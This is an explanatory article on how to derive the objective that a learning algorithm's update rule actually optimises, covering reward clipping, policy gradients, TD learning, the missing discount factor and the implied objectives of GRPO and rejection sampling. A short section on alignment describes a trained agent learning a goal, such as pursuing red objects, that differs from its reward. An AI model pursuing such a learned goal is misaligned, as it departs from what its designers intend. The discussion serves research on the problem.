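# Identifying the objective that a learning algorithm implicitly optimises

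## What it means for a learning algorithm to have an implicit objective

A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a computer model, called its parameters, in response to data. Its designers usually describe it by a quantity they want to improve, either a loss, which measures error and should go down, or a reward, which scores behaviour and should go up. That quantity is the stated objective. But the parameters change only through a line of code called the update rule, which may optimise a different quantity, the algorithm's implicit objective. The update rule may also not optimise any function at all. Most of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, but the same analysis applies to any rule that changes parameters step by step.

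### A machine with two buttons

Suppose a learner faces a machine with two buttons. Button A pays 10 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. Button B pays 1 every time. The payout is the reward, and the learner's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that it uses to choose a button.

One way to learn is to keep an estimate q of what each button pays, and to move the estimate a little towards the payout after every press:

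q ← q + α (r − q)

Here r is the reward and α is the step size, a small number such as 0.1. A single press of A can move its estimate q up or down by chance, but the expected update is α(2 − q). This is positive when q is below 2, negative when q is above 2, and zero when q is 2, so 2 is a fixed point. The expected update is also a step downhill on a loss, half the average squared difference between q and the reward. The slope of a function with respect to its parameters is called its gradient. With many parameters, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. So far the code matches the description, because the estimates settle at 2 and 1, and a learner that presses the button with the higher estimate ends up choosing A, which has the higher average reward.

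Suppose the designers now add a line that cuts every reward above 1 down to 1, a common way to keep updates from getting too large. They would probably still say that the learner maximises its average payout. But each 10 from button A now counts as 1, so the expected update becomes α(0.2 − q) and the fixed point drops to 0.2. The learner settles on B, which pays half as much on average. Its implicit objective is now the average clipped reward, which for this machine is the probability that a press pays anything.

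Most problems last for more than one press. The learner then cares about the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value of a situation, or state, is the expected return from following a policy from that state onward.

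### Policy gradient, Q-learning and Sarsa

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. The oldest version, REINFORCE, uses the return from the sampled episode as its estimate of how good the action was, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes. In its simplest form the rule is:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

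The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. The update moves the parameters in the direction that would make the action just taken more probable, by an amount proportional to the return that followed.

On the two-button machine, without the clipping, let one parameter θ set the probability of pressing A to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A press of A earns 2 on average and has the direction 1 − p; a press of B earns 1 and has the direction −p. Weighting each press by its probability gives an expected update of α p(1 − p). The average payout is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, and its slope with respect to θ is also p(1 − p), so the expected update is exactly α times the slope of the average payout. The rule has no finite fixed point because p(1 − p) is positive for every finite θ, so p approaches 1 but never reaches it.

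Value-based methods leave the policy implicit. They keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

and Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ is the state that follows and a′ is the action that the learner goes on to take there. Both compare the old estimate with a fresher one, built from the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what comes next. Q-learning fills in the best next action and Sarsa the next action really taken, a difference that can lead the two to different behaviour. On the two-button machine, where nothing comes next, both shrink to the rule for q above.

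Neither rule contains the gradient of the expected return, so the claim that a value-based method maximises return needs a proof, and the proof holds only under certain conditions.

### The algorithm's objective and the system's goal

The stated and implicit objectives both belong to the learning algorithm, but the trained system may also have a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes for a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training happen to be red. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent might walk to the door or to the red objects. Both habits earned the same reward in training, so inspecting the reward can't show which one the agent learned. If it has come to pursue red things, that is its learned goal,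 which can differ from the reward even when the update rule followed the reward perfectly.

A trained system may also have no learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through options internally and ranks them by a criterion represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching. On their account, most image classifiers are like the cap, because training selected them for low error and they do no searching themselves.

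"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses one term, "base objective", for both the implicit and the stated objective, but describing the two-button machine requires separate terms. The paper defines the base objective as whatever criterion the training process uses to choose between systems, which is an implicit objective. It then says that in reinforcement learning the base objective is generally the expected return, which is a stated objective. Treating the two as the same does no harm for many purposes, but adding one line of clipping to the algorithm is enough to make them differ.

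The designers of a learning algorithm may not have been able to state what they wanted as a reward, and analysing the update rule cannot repair a stated objective that was wrong from the start. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports a result by Bowling and others that a reward function that depends only on the current state and action can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so such a reward cannot capture the preferences of anyone who regards two values as incomparable.

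### What "optimises" can mean

People who say that an algorithm optimises a function may be making claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that the expected update is the gradient of the function at every setting of the parameters. The algorithm then climbs, on average, by the steepest route. The function is also unique apart from an added constant, because its slopes are all given. REINFORCE on the two-button machine passes this test, but its relatives in everyday use often do not. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, start from the fact that the true gradient of the discounted return weights the update at step t by γ to the power t. Many modern algorithms drop that weight, while still discounting the rewards inside the return. With an example of three states and two parameters, Nota and Thomas prove that for any γ below 1 the resulting expected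 update need not be the gradient of any function at all. (It still can be one in particular problems: in an episode of one step the missing weight equals 1.)

A weaker claim is that some function, called a Lyapunov function, always decreases along the learner's average path, whether or not the path is the steepest. If the quantity should rise instead, its negative serves as the Lyapunov function. Gradient descent always has one, namely the function being descended, but a learner can have a Lyapunov function without following any gradient. Suppose the expected update to two parameters x and y is a small step times (−x + y, −x − y). The parameters spiral in to (0, 0), and the squared distance x² + y² decreases throughout. Yet no function has this update as its gradient, because increasing y raises the update to x while increasing x lowers the update to y, and in a gradient those two effects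 would have to be equal.

The function x² + 2y² also falls along the spiral. It counts errors in y twice as heavily, so it expresses a different trade-off. The modest claim therefore leaves open which function is "the" objective, and we can't determine this by observing that both fall.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove a result that seems to close the gap between these two claims. If a rule takes small enough steps and lowers a loss L, its update can be written as −M⁻¹∇L, where the matrix M defines a new measure of distance between parameter settings. The rule is steepest descent under that measure. The proof requires only an acute angle between the update and the downhill direction; in the spiral, with x² + y² as the loss, the angle is 45 degrees everywhere. The result also covers rules that sometimes raise the loss, provided the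 loss is always lower after a certain number of steps than it was before them. The running average of the loss over that many steps then falls steadily, and the same argument applies to the average.

The construction works for any loss that falls as the algorithm runs, such as x² + y² or x² + 2y², and the matrix M may vary with position and time. It therefore does not prove that every effective algorithm has one true objective. Writing an algorithm as steepest descent requires little of the algorithm, so evidence for a particular loss has to come from elsewhere.

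The weakest claim is only that the point where learning stops satisfies some condition of optimality. The standard example is Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the returns of the best possible policy. Another example is TD(0), which evaluates a fixed policy by applying the Sarsa idea to states instead of actions. Its expected update is not in general a gradient, but Nota and Thomas cite a proof that, when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, TD(0) converges under standard conditions to a unique point whose error is at most a known multiple of the smallest error those features allow. The guarantee no longer holds if a neural network replaces the weighted sum, and TD can then diverge.

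An algorithm may lack even this. Nota and Thomas construct a problem with γ = 0 in which the update without the outer discount drives the policy towards a total reward of −99 per episode, while the opposite policy would earn +99. The policy it approaches is the worst possible under both the discounted and undiscounted returns.

### Functions that fit any endpoint

A claim about endpoints is also weak because any endpoint maximises some function, such as the one equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The same construction works for behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can credit any system with the objective of taking exactly the actions it takes, and by that standard a bottle cap perfectly optimises for behaving like a bottle cap. Such functions are correct but useless, since one has to know the endpoint or the behaviour before writing them down.

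So showing that a learning algorithm's endpoint maximises something is not yet a finding. A useful objective has to predict something that was not used to construct it, and there are two natural predictions to require.

An implicit objective can predict, among other things, the path a learner takes to its endpoint. For the clipped two-button learner, the average squared gap between its estimates q and the clipped reward determines the expected update at every q. If the estimate for A starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, this function predicts an average estimate of 0.13 after ten presses of A, on the way to 0.2. A function that is 1 at the endpoint and 0 elsewhere is flat along the whole path, so it predicts no movement.

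The other is where the learner ends up after the data change. Suppose an observer sees only that the clipped learner prefers button B, and guesses that it dislikes risk, perhaps maximising the average payout minus half the standard deviation. This guess fits the behaviour, because A scores 2 − 2 = 0 and B scores 1. Changing the machine so that A pays 3 every time would distinguish risk aversion from clipping. The risk-averse function predicts a decisive switch to A, which now scores 3 to B's 1, while the clipped reward predicts a tie, because both buttons now count as 1.

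Predictions about a learner's path matter even more when learning has no endpoint, because the direction of the next update is then most of what there is to know about the learner. Abel and colleagues prefer to treat learning as continual adaptation, and object to the common view of it as a search that stops once it finds a solution. They quote Sutton and Barto's point, from their standard textbook, that an agent can always be trying to increase its reward without the reward ever reaching its maximum.

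### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Many of its arguments about danger start from the premise that a system trained on reward will maximise reward. This premise combines the claim that the algorithm increases expected reward with the claim that the trained system has adopted reward as its goal.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the second premise, chiefly for policy-gradient methods. In these methods, reward multiplies an update, which strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching the goal. Turner also denies that convergence theorems support the premise, because they require the learner to try everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy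 itself. Other alignment researchers dispute how far this argument applies to highly capable systems, and Turner grants that the choice of algorithm might affect whether a trained agent pursues reward.

The first claim gets less attention but is no safer to assume. Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that the implementations left out the outer discount weight. Only one of the eight accompanying papers acknowledged the omission.

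## Deriving the objective from the update rule

Anyone who compares the library code with the published formula can see that the outer discount weight is missing. Working out what the code does without it takes a derivation. The same six steps work for most learning algorithms:

1. Write everything that changes the parameters as one update, θ ← θ + α g, where g is computed from a batch of data. Include terms that the optimiser adds outside the loss.
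2. Mark every quantity in g that depends on the parameters but that the code treats as a constant. Common ones are stopped gradients (places where the programmer tells the software not to differentiate) and normalisers computed from the batch. Mark clipping too, because it sets slopes to zero outside some range.
3. Average g over the random data and samples, with θ held fixed. This gives the expected update F(θ), which attaches an arrow to every setting of the parameters. Mathematicians call such an object a vector field.
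4. Test whether F is a gradient. Differentiate each component of F with respect to each parameter, arrange the results in a square matrix, and check that the matrix is symmetric.
5. If it is symmetric, integrate F to recover the function it climbs.
6. Compare that function with the stated objective.

### A weighted log loss

Suppose a model predicts the probability p that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the true probability is 0.1 for every patient. The log loss is −log p for a patient who has pneumonia and −log(1 − p) for one who does not. The average loss is lowest when p equals the true probability. The designers worry about missed cases, so they multiply the loss by 9 for patients who have pneumonia.

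Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as for the two-button machine. A positive case now raises θ by 9α(1 − p), and a negative case lowers it by αp. A tenth of the cases are positive, so apart from the step size the expected update is

F = 0.1 × 9(1 − p) − 0.9p = 0.9(1 − p) − 0.9p

This is zero at p = 0.5. With one parameter, the matrix in step 4 has a single entry, so it is always symmetric. Integrating F gives 0.9 log p + 0.9 log(1 − p), which is a multiple of the ordinary log score in a population where half the patients have pneumonia. The update rule therefore optimises the log score for this reweighted population, where 0.5 is the correct probability but is five times the actual rate among the real patients.

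The distortion is harmless if a doctor only uses the output to decide whether to treat. Treating when p exceeds 0.5 means treating when the true chance exceeds 0.1, which is the right threshold if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who needs the true chance has to convert p to p/(p + 9(1 − p)).

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) derive the general formula, in which the best prediction for a class is its weight times its true chance, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. They also tested whether training on a weighted loss is the best way to get a low weighted loss, using chest X-rays and CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. One class usually had 99 times the weight of any other. They trained some networks with the weights, and trained others without them and then converted the predictions with the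 formula.

The converted predictions had the lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons, by between 1.4% and 27%. For pneumonia, their loss was 0.749, compared with 0.805. The final classifications improved less, and for two of the chest conditions they did not improve.

Autor and colleagues' explanation is that the weights reduce what a model gains by learning. For example, a model might not yet be able to tell apart two equally common groups of patients, with true chances of 0.3 and 0.7. Learning to separate them lowers the unweighted log loss by 0.082. Under weights of 99 to 1, scaled to average 1, the best predictions for the two groups are 0.977 and 0.996. Because these are so close, separating the groups lowers the loss by only about 0.003, and the push towards finding the difference is weak. The effect reverses at extreme probabilities, so weights might help where the early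 learning is very easy. The conversion is also essential, because unweighted models whose predictions Autor and colleagues left unconverted did worse on the weighted loss than models trained with the weights.

The derivation correctly identifies the target of the weighted code, but it can't show how close a real model will come to that target. In this case, a model trained on a different function came closer than the one trained with the weighted code.

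### The REINFORCE identity

The X-rays come from outside the model. A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so the probabilities used for averaging in step 3 depend on θ. Let z be a sample, such as a button press or a whole episode, with probability p_θ(z) and score R(z). The expected score is J(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) R(z). Only the probabilities depend on θ, so

∇J = Σ R(z) ∇p_θ(z)

A learner can't estimate this sum by averaging over samples, because the terms are not weighted by their probabilities. But the slope of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so p ∇log p can replace ∇p:

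∇J = Σ p_θ(z) R(z) ∇log p_θ(z)

The right-hand side is the average of R(z) ∇log p_θ(z) over samples from the current policy. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) present REINFORCE as stochastic gradient ascent based on this identity. The identity also explains why the expected update on the two-button machine exactly matched the slope of the average payout.

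Subtracting a constant from R doesn't change the average update. The average of ∇log p is Σ ∇p, the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. Programmers subtract a typical score from R to reduce noise in the updates.

The weight on a sample can also depend on the rest of the batch. Davis and Recht study language models that sample several answers to a question, each marked right or wrong. The weight on each answer depends on its own mark and on how many of the others were correct. For any such rule, the expected update has the form κ(p) ∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer and κ is a function determined by the weighting rule. The objective is therefore the integral of κ with respect to p.

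Suppose, for example, that the code samples two answers and reinforces a correct one only when the other is wrong, on the theory that a question answered correctly twice needs no more practice. The other answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so each answer contributes (1 − p) ∇p on average. This integrates to p − p²/2, or half of 1 − (1 − p)², and 1 − (1 − p)² is the probability that at least one of two answers is correct. A line that looks like a way to save effort has changed the objective from success in one attempt to success in two. (The same calculation yields the objectives of GRPO and rejection sampling, two methods for training language models.)

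### The symmetry test

Every update so far has been a gradient, but an update to two or more parameters need not be. If the update F is the gradient of some function f, then for any two parameters x and y, the x component of F changes with y at the same rate as the y component changes with x, because both rates are the same second derivative of f. The matrix of F's partial derivatives is therefore symmetric. Conversely, if this matrix is symmetric throughout a region without holes, F is a gradient there, and integrating it along any path between two points in the region gives the same total.

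The spiral (−x + y, −x − y) fails the test. Its matrix of partial derivatives is

| | change in x | change in y |
|---|---|---|
| update to x | −1 | 1 |
| update to y | −1 | −1 |

Integrating the update from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives a result that depends on the path. Moving first along x and then along y gives −1/2 − 3/2 = −2, while moving first along y and then along x gives −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. No function can have this update as its gradient, because it would need two different values at (1, 1).

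The spiral still has x² + y² as a Lyapunov function, because the matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which pulls the parameters straight towards the centre, and an antisymmetric part, which only turns them around it. Turning leaves the distance from the centre unchanged. (In games between several learners the turning can dominate, and the parameters may cycle.)

An optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size can make a true gradient fail the symmetry test. For example, the loss x² + xy + y² has the downhill direction (−2x − y, −x − 2y), which passes because both off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are −1. If the optimiser doubles the step for x, the update becomes (−4x − 2y, −x − 2y), which fails because those entries are now −2 and −1. The loss still falls, so it makes sense to divide out such scaling before applying the test.

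For a large neural network, the matrix is too big to build. One can instead pick two random directions, u and v, and compare the change in F along u, measured in direction v, with the change in F along v, measured in direction u. Automatic differentiation can compute both numbers without building the matrix. A gap larger than the sampling noise means that F is not a gradient.

### The missing discount factor

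Nota and Thomas use the symmetry test to prove their result about policy-gradient code. The gradient of the expected discounted return is the average of

Σ γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

over episodes, where Q is the expected discounted return from step t onward. The factor that common code drops is the outer γᵗ, which shrinks the whole contribution of step t because, seen from the start of the episode, that step lies t steps in the future.

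Their proof uses an episode of at most two steps. In the opening state, "continue" leads to a second state and "stop" ends the episode, and neither pays anything. In the second state, "take" pays 1, "leave" pays 0, and both end the episode. The learner continues with probability p₁ and takes with probability p₂, each set by its own parameter through the same S-shaped curve as before. Continuing is worth γp₂, and the learner reaches the second state with probability p₁, so the shortened update has the components

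F₁ = γ p₂ × p₁(1 − p₁)

F₂ = p₁ × p₂(1 − p₂)

The derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ is γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂). The derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁ is the same expression without γ. These derivatives differ at every setting of the parameters when γ is below 1, so no function has F as its gradient, even in a small region. Restoring the outer factor multiplies F₂ by γ, and the update becomes the gradient of γp₁p₂, the expected discounted return.

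The general cause is that the policy affects which states the learner visits. Nota and Thomas show that the shortened update is a sum over states of the gradient of each state's value times a weight that reflects how often the learner visits that state. The update would be the gradient of a weighted sum of values if these weights were constant, but they change with the policy and the code never differentiates them.

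In the two-step example this does little damage. Both components are always positive, so p₁p₂ keeps rising. In the problem where the learner approaches the worst possible policy, a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 over action 2 in every state, and γ = 0. The rewards are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
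| Always action 2 | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

The choice at step 2 determines the reward at step 3, but with γ = 0 the code credits each choice only with its immediate reward. Step 1 contributes 2p(1 − p) to the expected update and step 2 contributes −4p(1 − p). Step 3 contributes nothing because the action there makes no difference. The sum is −2p(1 − p), which drives p to 0.

Either consistent treatment of discounting would have driven p to 1. Restoring the outer factor would give step 2 zero weight and make the update 2p(1 − p). If nothing were discounted, step 2 would be credited with the reward of 100 and the update would be 198p(1 − p). The common code gives step 2 full weight, as if it did not discount, but credits it only with its immediate reward.

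The symmetry test always passes when there is only one parameter, so only the comparison in step 6 can detect this failure. The expected update is the gradient of −2p, so the algorithm has an implicit objective in the strongest sense, but that objective is the reverse of both the discounted and the undiscounted return.

Nota and Thomas say that a restriction similar to forcing a policy to act the same way in every state arises whenever the learner can't fully observe its situation or uses one network for many states. This is their reply to the possible objection that no sensible designer would impose such a restriction. They also say that longer problems produce the same kind of failure with γ at 0.99 or higher.

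Nota and Thomas's theorem is narrower than the title of their paper suggests. It covers updates summed over whole episodes of the current policy, with exact values for Q. Some of the eight algorithms they surveyed reuse old data or add bonuses for randomness, so the theorem does not settle whether each complete algorithm follows a gradient. It does contradict the papers introducing A3C and ACKTR, which present the shortened expression as the gradient of the expected return. Methods that drop the factor still work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave the reason as an open question.

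### Temporal-difference learning

TD(0), the method for estimating the value of each state under a fixed policy, fails the test for a different reason. Its update is

θ ← θ + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] ∇V(s)

The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error. The rule is gradient descent on half the square of this error, with one term left out. V(s′) also depends on θ, so the full gradient has an additional term containing γ∇V(s′). *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) identifies this omission as the difference between TD and gradient descent.

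Suppose an episode goes from state A to state B with no reward, then ends with a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and each state has its own estimate. The expected TD(0) update is 0.9V(B) − V(A) for A and 1 − V(B) for B. Raising the estimate for B raises the update for A by 0.9 times as much, but changing the estimate for A has no effect on the update for B. The matrix of these derivatives is therefore asymmetric, so TD(0) is not following the gradient of any function. It still converges to the correct values, V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0.9.

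Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why TD(0) reaches the parameters θ* where it settles. They assume that the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features and that the learner visits states as often as the policy does in the long run. A state's gap is the difference between its current estimate and its estimate at θ*. They define a function f as (1 − γ) times the average squared gap, plus γ times half the average squared change in the gap from one state to the next. The matrix of the TD(0) update has the same symmetric part as the matrix of a downhill step on f. Any remaining part only turns the parameters around θ*, as in the spiral.

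The squared distance from θ to θ* therefore falls at a rate of exactly 2f along the average path, so the squared distance is a Lyapunov function. Liu and Olshevsky describe TD(0) more loosely as attempting to minimise f, but their result does not show that f itself falls at every moment. If the process is reversible, meaning that it looks statistically the same when run backwards, the turning part vanishes and TD(0) follows the gradient of f, up to a constant factor.

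The result depends on where the data come from. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives the standard demonstration, a problem on which TD(0) diverges when it learns from states visited in the wrong proportions. In a smaller example of how this can happen, two states have estimated values θ and 2θ, every reward is 0, and the data contain only moves from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, the temporal-difference error is 1.8θ − θ = 0.8θ, so θ grows without limit although the true values are 0. If the episode ended after the second state and the data included that final step, the step would contribute −4θ to the update and outweigh the growth.

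An obvious fix is to restore the missing term, which gives Baird's residual-gradient method. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this method is true stochastic gradient descent and converges to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with neural networks. But its objective may be the wrong one. Suppose that A leads to B or C with equal probability, B gives a reward of 4, C gives 0, and there is no discounting. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 0. At these values, the average squared TD error, summed over an episode, is 4, because the move out of A always produces an error of 2 or −2. The estimates 2, 3 and 1 reduce the total to 2 by spreading the error over two steps. Residual gradient with one sampled next state settles on these wrong estimates, while TD(0) finds the true values.

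The Bellman error should be zero. It is the gap between a state's estimated value and the average of the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Taking the average before squaring removes the penalty for randomness in the reward and next state. However, a learner needs two independent samples of what follows each state to estimate the gradient of the squared Bellman error without bias, and ordinary experience provides only one.

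Later methods avoid this by minimising an objective that is zero at TD(0)'s fixed point. GTD minimises the squared length of TD's expected update. Its successors GTD2 and TDC minimise the mean-square projected Bellman error, as *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) sets out. This error measures the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. In the example with estimates θ and 2θ, the squared length of the expected update is a multiple of θ², so gradient descent on it brings θ back to 0.

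These methods prevent divergence on Baird's problem, but *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) describes their convergence there as still very slow. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that also omits part of the gradient, nevertheless reached human-level play on Atari games. A well-defined objective evidently does not decide whether a method works in practice.

### Common mistakes

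The most common mistake is to ignore a stopped gradient. Programmers usually write TD as a squared loss between V(s) and a target, and block the gradient through the target. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* describes each update as one step on a loss whose target is frozen at the current parameters, so the loss changes from one step to the next. In the diverging example, with θ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the target is 1.8 and half the squared error is 0.32. The update moves θ to 1.08, which lowers the loss against the frozen target to 0.26. The target then moves to 1.94, which raises the loss to 0.37. The same thing happens at every step, so the estimates get steadily worse even though each update lowers the loss against its own frozen target.

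Another mistake is to treat the loss that the software logs as the objective. For REINFORCE, programmers typically write the loss as −G log π(a | s) because its derivative with the samples held fixed gives the right update, but its value means little. On the unclipped two-button machine, the average logged loss nearly doubles, from 0.56 to 1.04, when the learner improves from pressing the better button a tenth of the time to pressing it half the time. The loss approaches zero as the learner comes to press the same button every time, whether that button is the better or the worse one. The logged loss can also leave out terms that affect learning, such as a pull of the parameters towards zero that the optimiser applies separately.

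A derivation can also go wrong by overlooking that the sampling depends on the parameters. Suppose the learner on the same machine collects a large batch while pressing each button half the time, then minimises −G log π on that batch until it stops improving. This is again the weighted log loss, with payouts as the weights. Button A pays 2 on average, twice as much as B, so with equal presses it carries twice the total weight, and the best fit is p = 2/3. If the learner instead draws new samples after every update, the same line of code pushes p towards 1.

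Many practical algorithms fall between these cases. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, builds a loss from a batch of data, takes several optimisation steps on that loss, and then collects a new batch. Nota and Thomas point out that each loss has a gradient because its data are fixed, but that the updates may still not follow the gradient of any single function as the policy and its data change together.

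## Objectives implied by the algorithms that train language models

Developers teach language models to reason partly by reinforcement learning on questions, such as maths problems, whose answers a checker can mark right (1) or wrong (0). The best-known algorithms of this kind differ mainly in the weight they put on each sampled answer. Designers usually defend their weights as a way to reduce noise, but Davis and Recht also show which objective each set of weights implies.

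### One formula for many weighting rules

Suppose the code samples M answers to a question, and let p be the chance that each answer is correct. For a given answer, let s be the number of correct answers among the other M − 1. The code gives that answer weight b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong.

For a fixed s, the REINFORCE identity turns the average update from this answer into b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p), which equals (b_s − a_s) ∇p. The other answers are independent draws, so s follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over s gives the expected update κ(p) ∇p, with

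κ(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) C(M−1, s) pˢ (1 − p)^(M−1−s)

where s runs from 0 to M − 1 and C(M−1, s) counts the ways to choose which s of the other answers are correct. Write h(p) for the integral of κ. The algorithm as a whole climbs the average of h(p) over all the questions.

REINFORCE has b_s = 1 and a_s = 0, so κ = 1 and h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling throws the wrong answers away and averages over the right ones. A right answer then shares the update with s others, so its weight is M/(s + 1), and the sum simplifies to

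κ(p) = (1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) / p

The numerator is the chance that at least one of the M answers is correct. When that chance is close to 1, κ is close to 1/p, the slope of log p. *ANCORA* (2026) states the same result differently: given at least one success, the expected update is exactly the gradient of log p, and batches without a success contribute nothing. Davis and Recht point out that one could target log p exactly by sampling until there are a fixed number of correct answers, although this could take a very long time for a question that the model almost never solves.

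The gap between the finite version and log p is largest for hard questions. At a success rate of 1%, the slope of log p is 100, but κ can never exceed M, so with eight samples the weight stays below 8. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the finite objective in terms of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Rejection sampling with M answers performs gradient ascent on pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@M/M. Drawing more answers therefore changes the objective as well as making the update less noisy.

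### GRPO

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each answer in a group of answers to the same question, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The published version also clips large updates, divides by the length of each answer and adds a penalty, but we ignore these for now.

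In a very large group the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A right answer then has the weight (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one −p/√(p(1 − p)), so

κ(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

We can integrate this by substituting p = sin²ψ. A small change in p is then 2 sin ψ cos ψ times the change in ψ, and √(p(1 − p)) is sin ψ cos ψ. Dividing the first by the second gives 2 times the change in ψ, so the objective is 2ψ, or 2 arcsin√p.

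Statisticians have long used the arcsine. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies it as the variance-stabilising transform for a proportion, meaning that an estimated success rate has about the same noise on this scale whatever the true rate. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that GRPO gives every question equal weight when progress is measured on this scale, apart from narrow ranges near 0 and 1. Raising a success rate from 1% to 4% then counts for about as much as raising one from 50% to 60%. Under the objective p, the second improvement would count for over three times as much as the first, and under log p the first would count for far more than the second.

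Real groups are small. With q_s = s/M and a small constant ε that prevents division by zero, Davis and Recht give GRPO's weights as

b_s = (1 − q_{s+1}) / (√(q_{s+1}(1 − q_{s+1})) + ε)

a_s = −q_s / (√(q_s(1 − q_s)) + ε)

If ε is negligible, the difference becomes

b_s − a_s = √((M − s − 1)/(s + 1)) + √(s/(M − s))

When M = 2, the difference is 1 + 0 if the other answer is wrong and 0 + 1 if it is right. So κ(p) = (1 − p) + p = 1, and GRPO with two samples has exactly the objective p, the same as REINFORCE. This is because only groups with one right and one wrong answer produce an update. These groups always have a standard deviation of 1/2, and dividing by a fixed number only changes the step size. The same holds for three samples, where every group with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of √2/3.

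The objective first departs from p at four samples, but only slightly, as the weight κ ranges from 1.62 at p = 0.5 to 1.73 at p = 0 and p = 1. With M samples, κ is √(M − 1) at p = 0, whereas the arcsine objective would make it infinite. With 16 samples, a question the model almost never solves gets about twice the weight of one it solves half the time.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the arcsine objective by a different route and adds that the result describes updates on answers sampled from the current model. GRPO as published can take several steps on answers from an older version of the model, and the arcsine is not the objective of those later steps.

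### Two questions that compete

The choice of h can matter even though h only rescales the success rate. Suppose that one parameter x between 0 and 1 gives a model a success rate of 0.8x on one question and 0.6(1 − x) on another, so that getting better at either makes it worse at the other.

The sum of the two success rates is 0.6 + 0.2x, which is highest at x = 1. The sum of their logarithms is log x + log(1 − x) plus a constant, which is highest at x = 1/2. For the arcsine, the best x satisfies

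0.8/√(p₁(1 − p₁)) = 0.6/√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves a linear equation with the solution x = 8/11. The three learners receive the same marks from the same checker, and they end up here:

| Objective | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average, one attempt | Average, best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| arcsin√p | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
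| log p | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

The order in the last column is the reverse of the order in the column before it. A learner that maximises p ends up with no chance of solving the second question, however many attempts it makes.

The result here also depends on group size. By the finite-sample formula, GRPO with eight samples or fewer also ends up failing the second question. With 16 samples it ends at about (0.63, 0.13), and it reaches the arcsine solution only with much larger groups. Rejection sampling gets close to its limit with smaller groups, ending at (0.41, 0.29) with eight samples.

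Davis and Recht doubt that the implied objective should decide which algorithm to use. With a single question, the same policy maximises every increasing h. With many questions and a sufficiently expressive model, the best policy under every h is to answer every question correctly every time. In the example, a second parameter that let the model improve on each question separately would remove the conflict. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which give comparable results with enough data. They see no reason to prefer any h to p itself.

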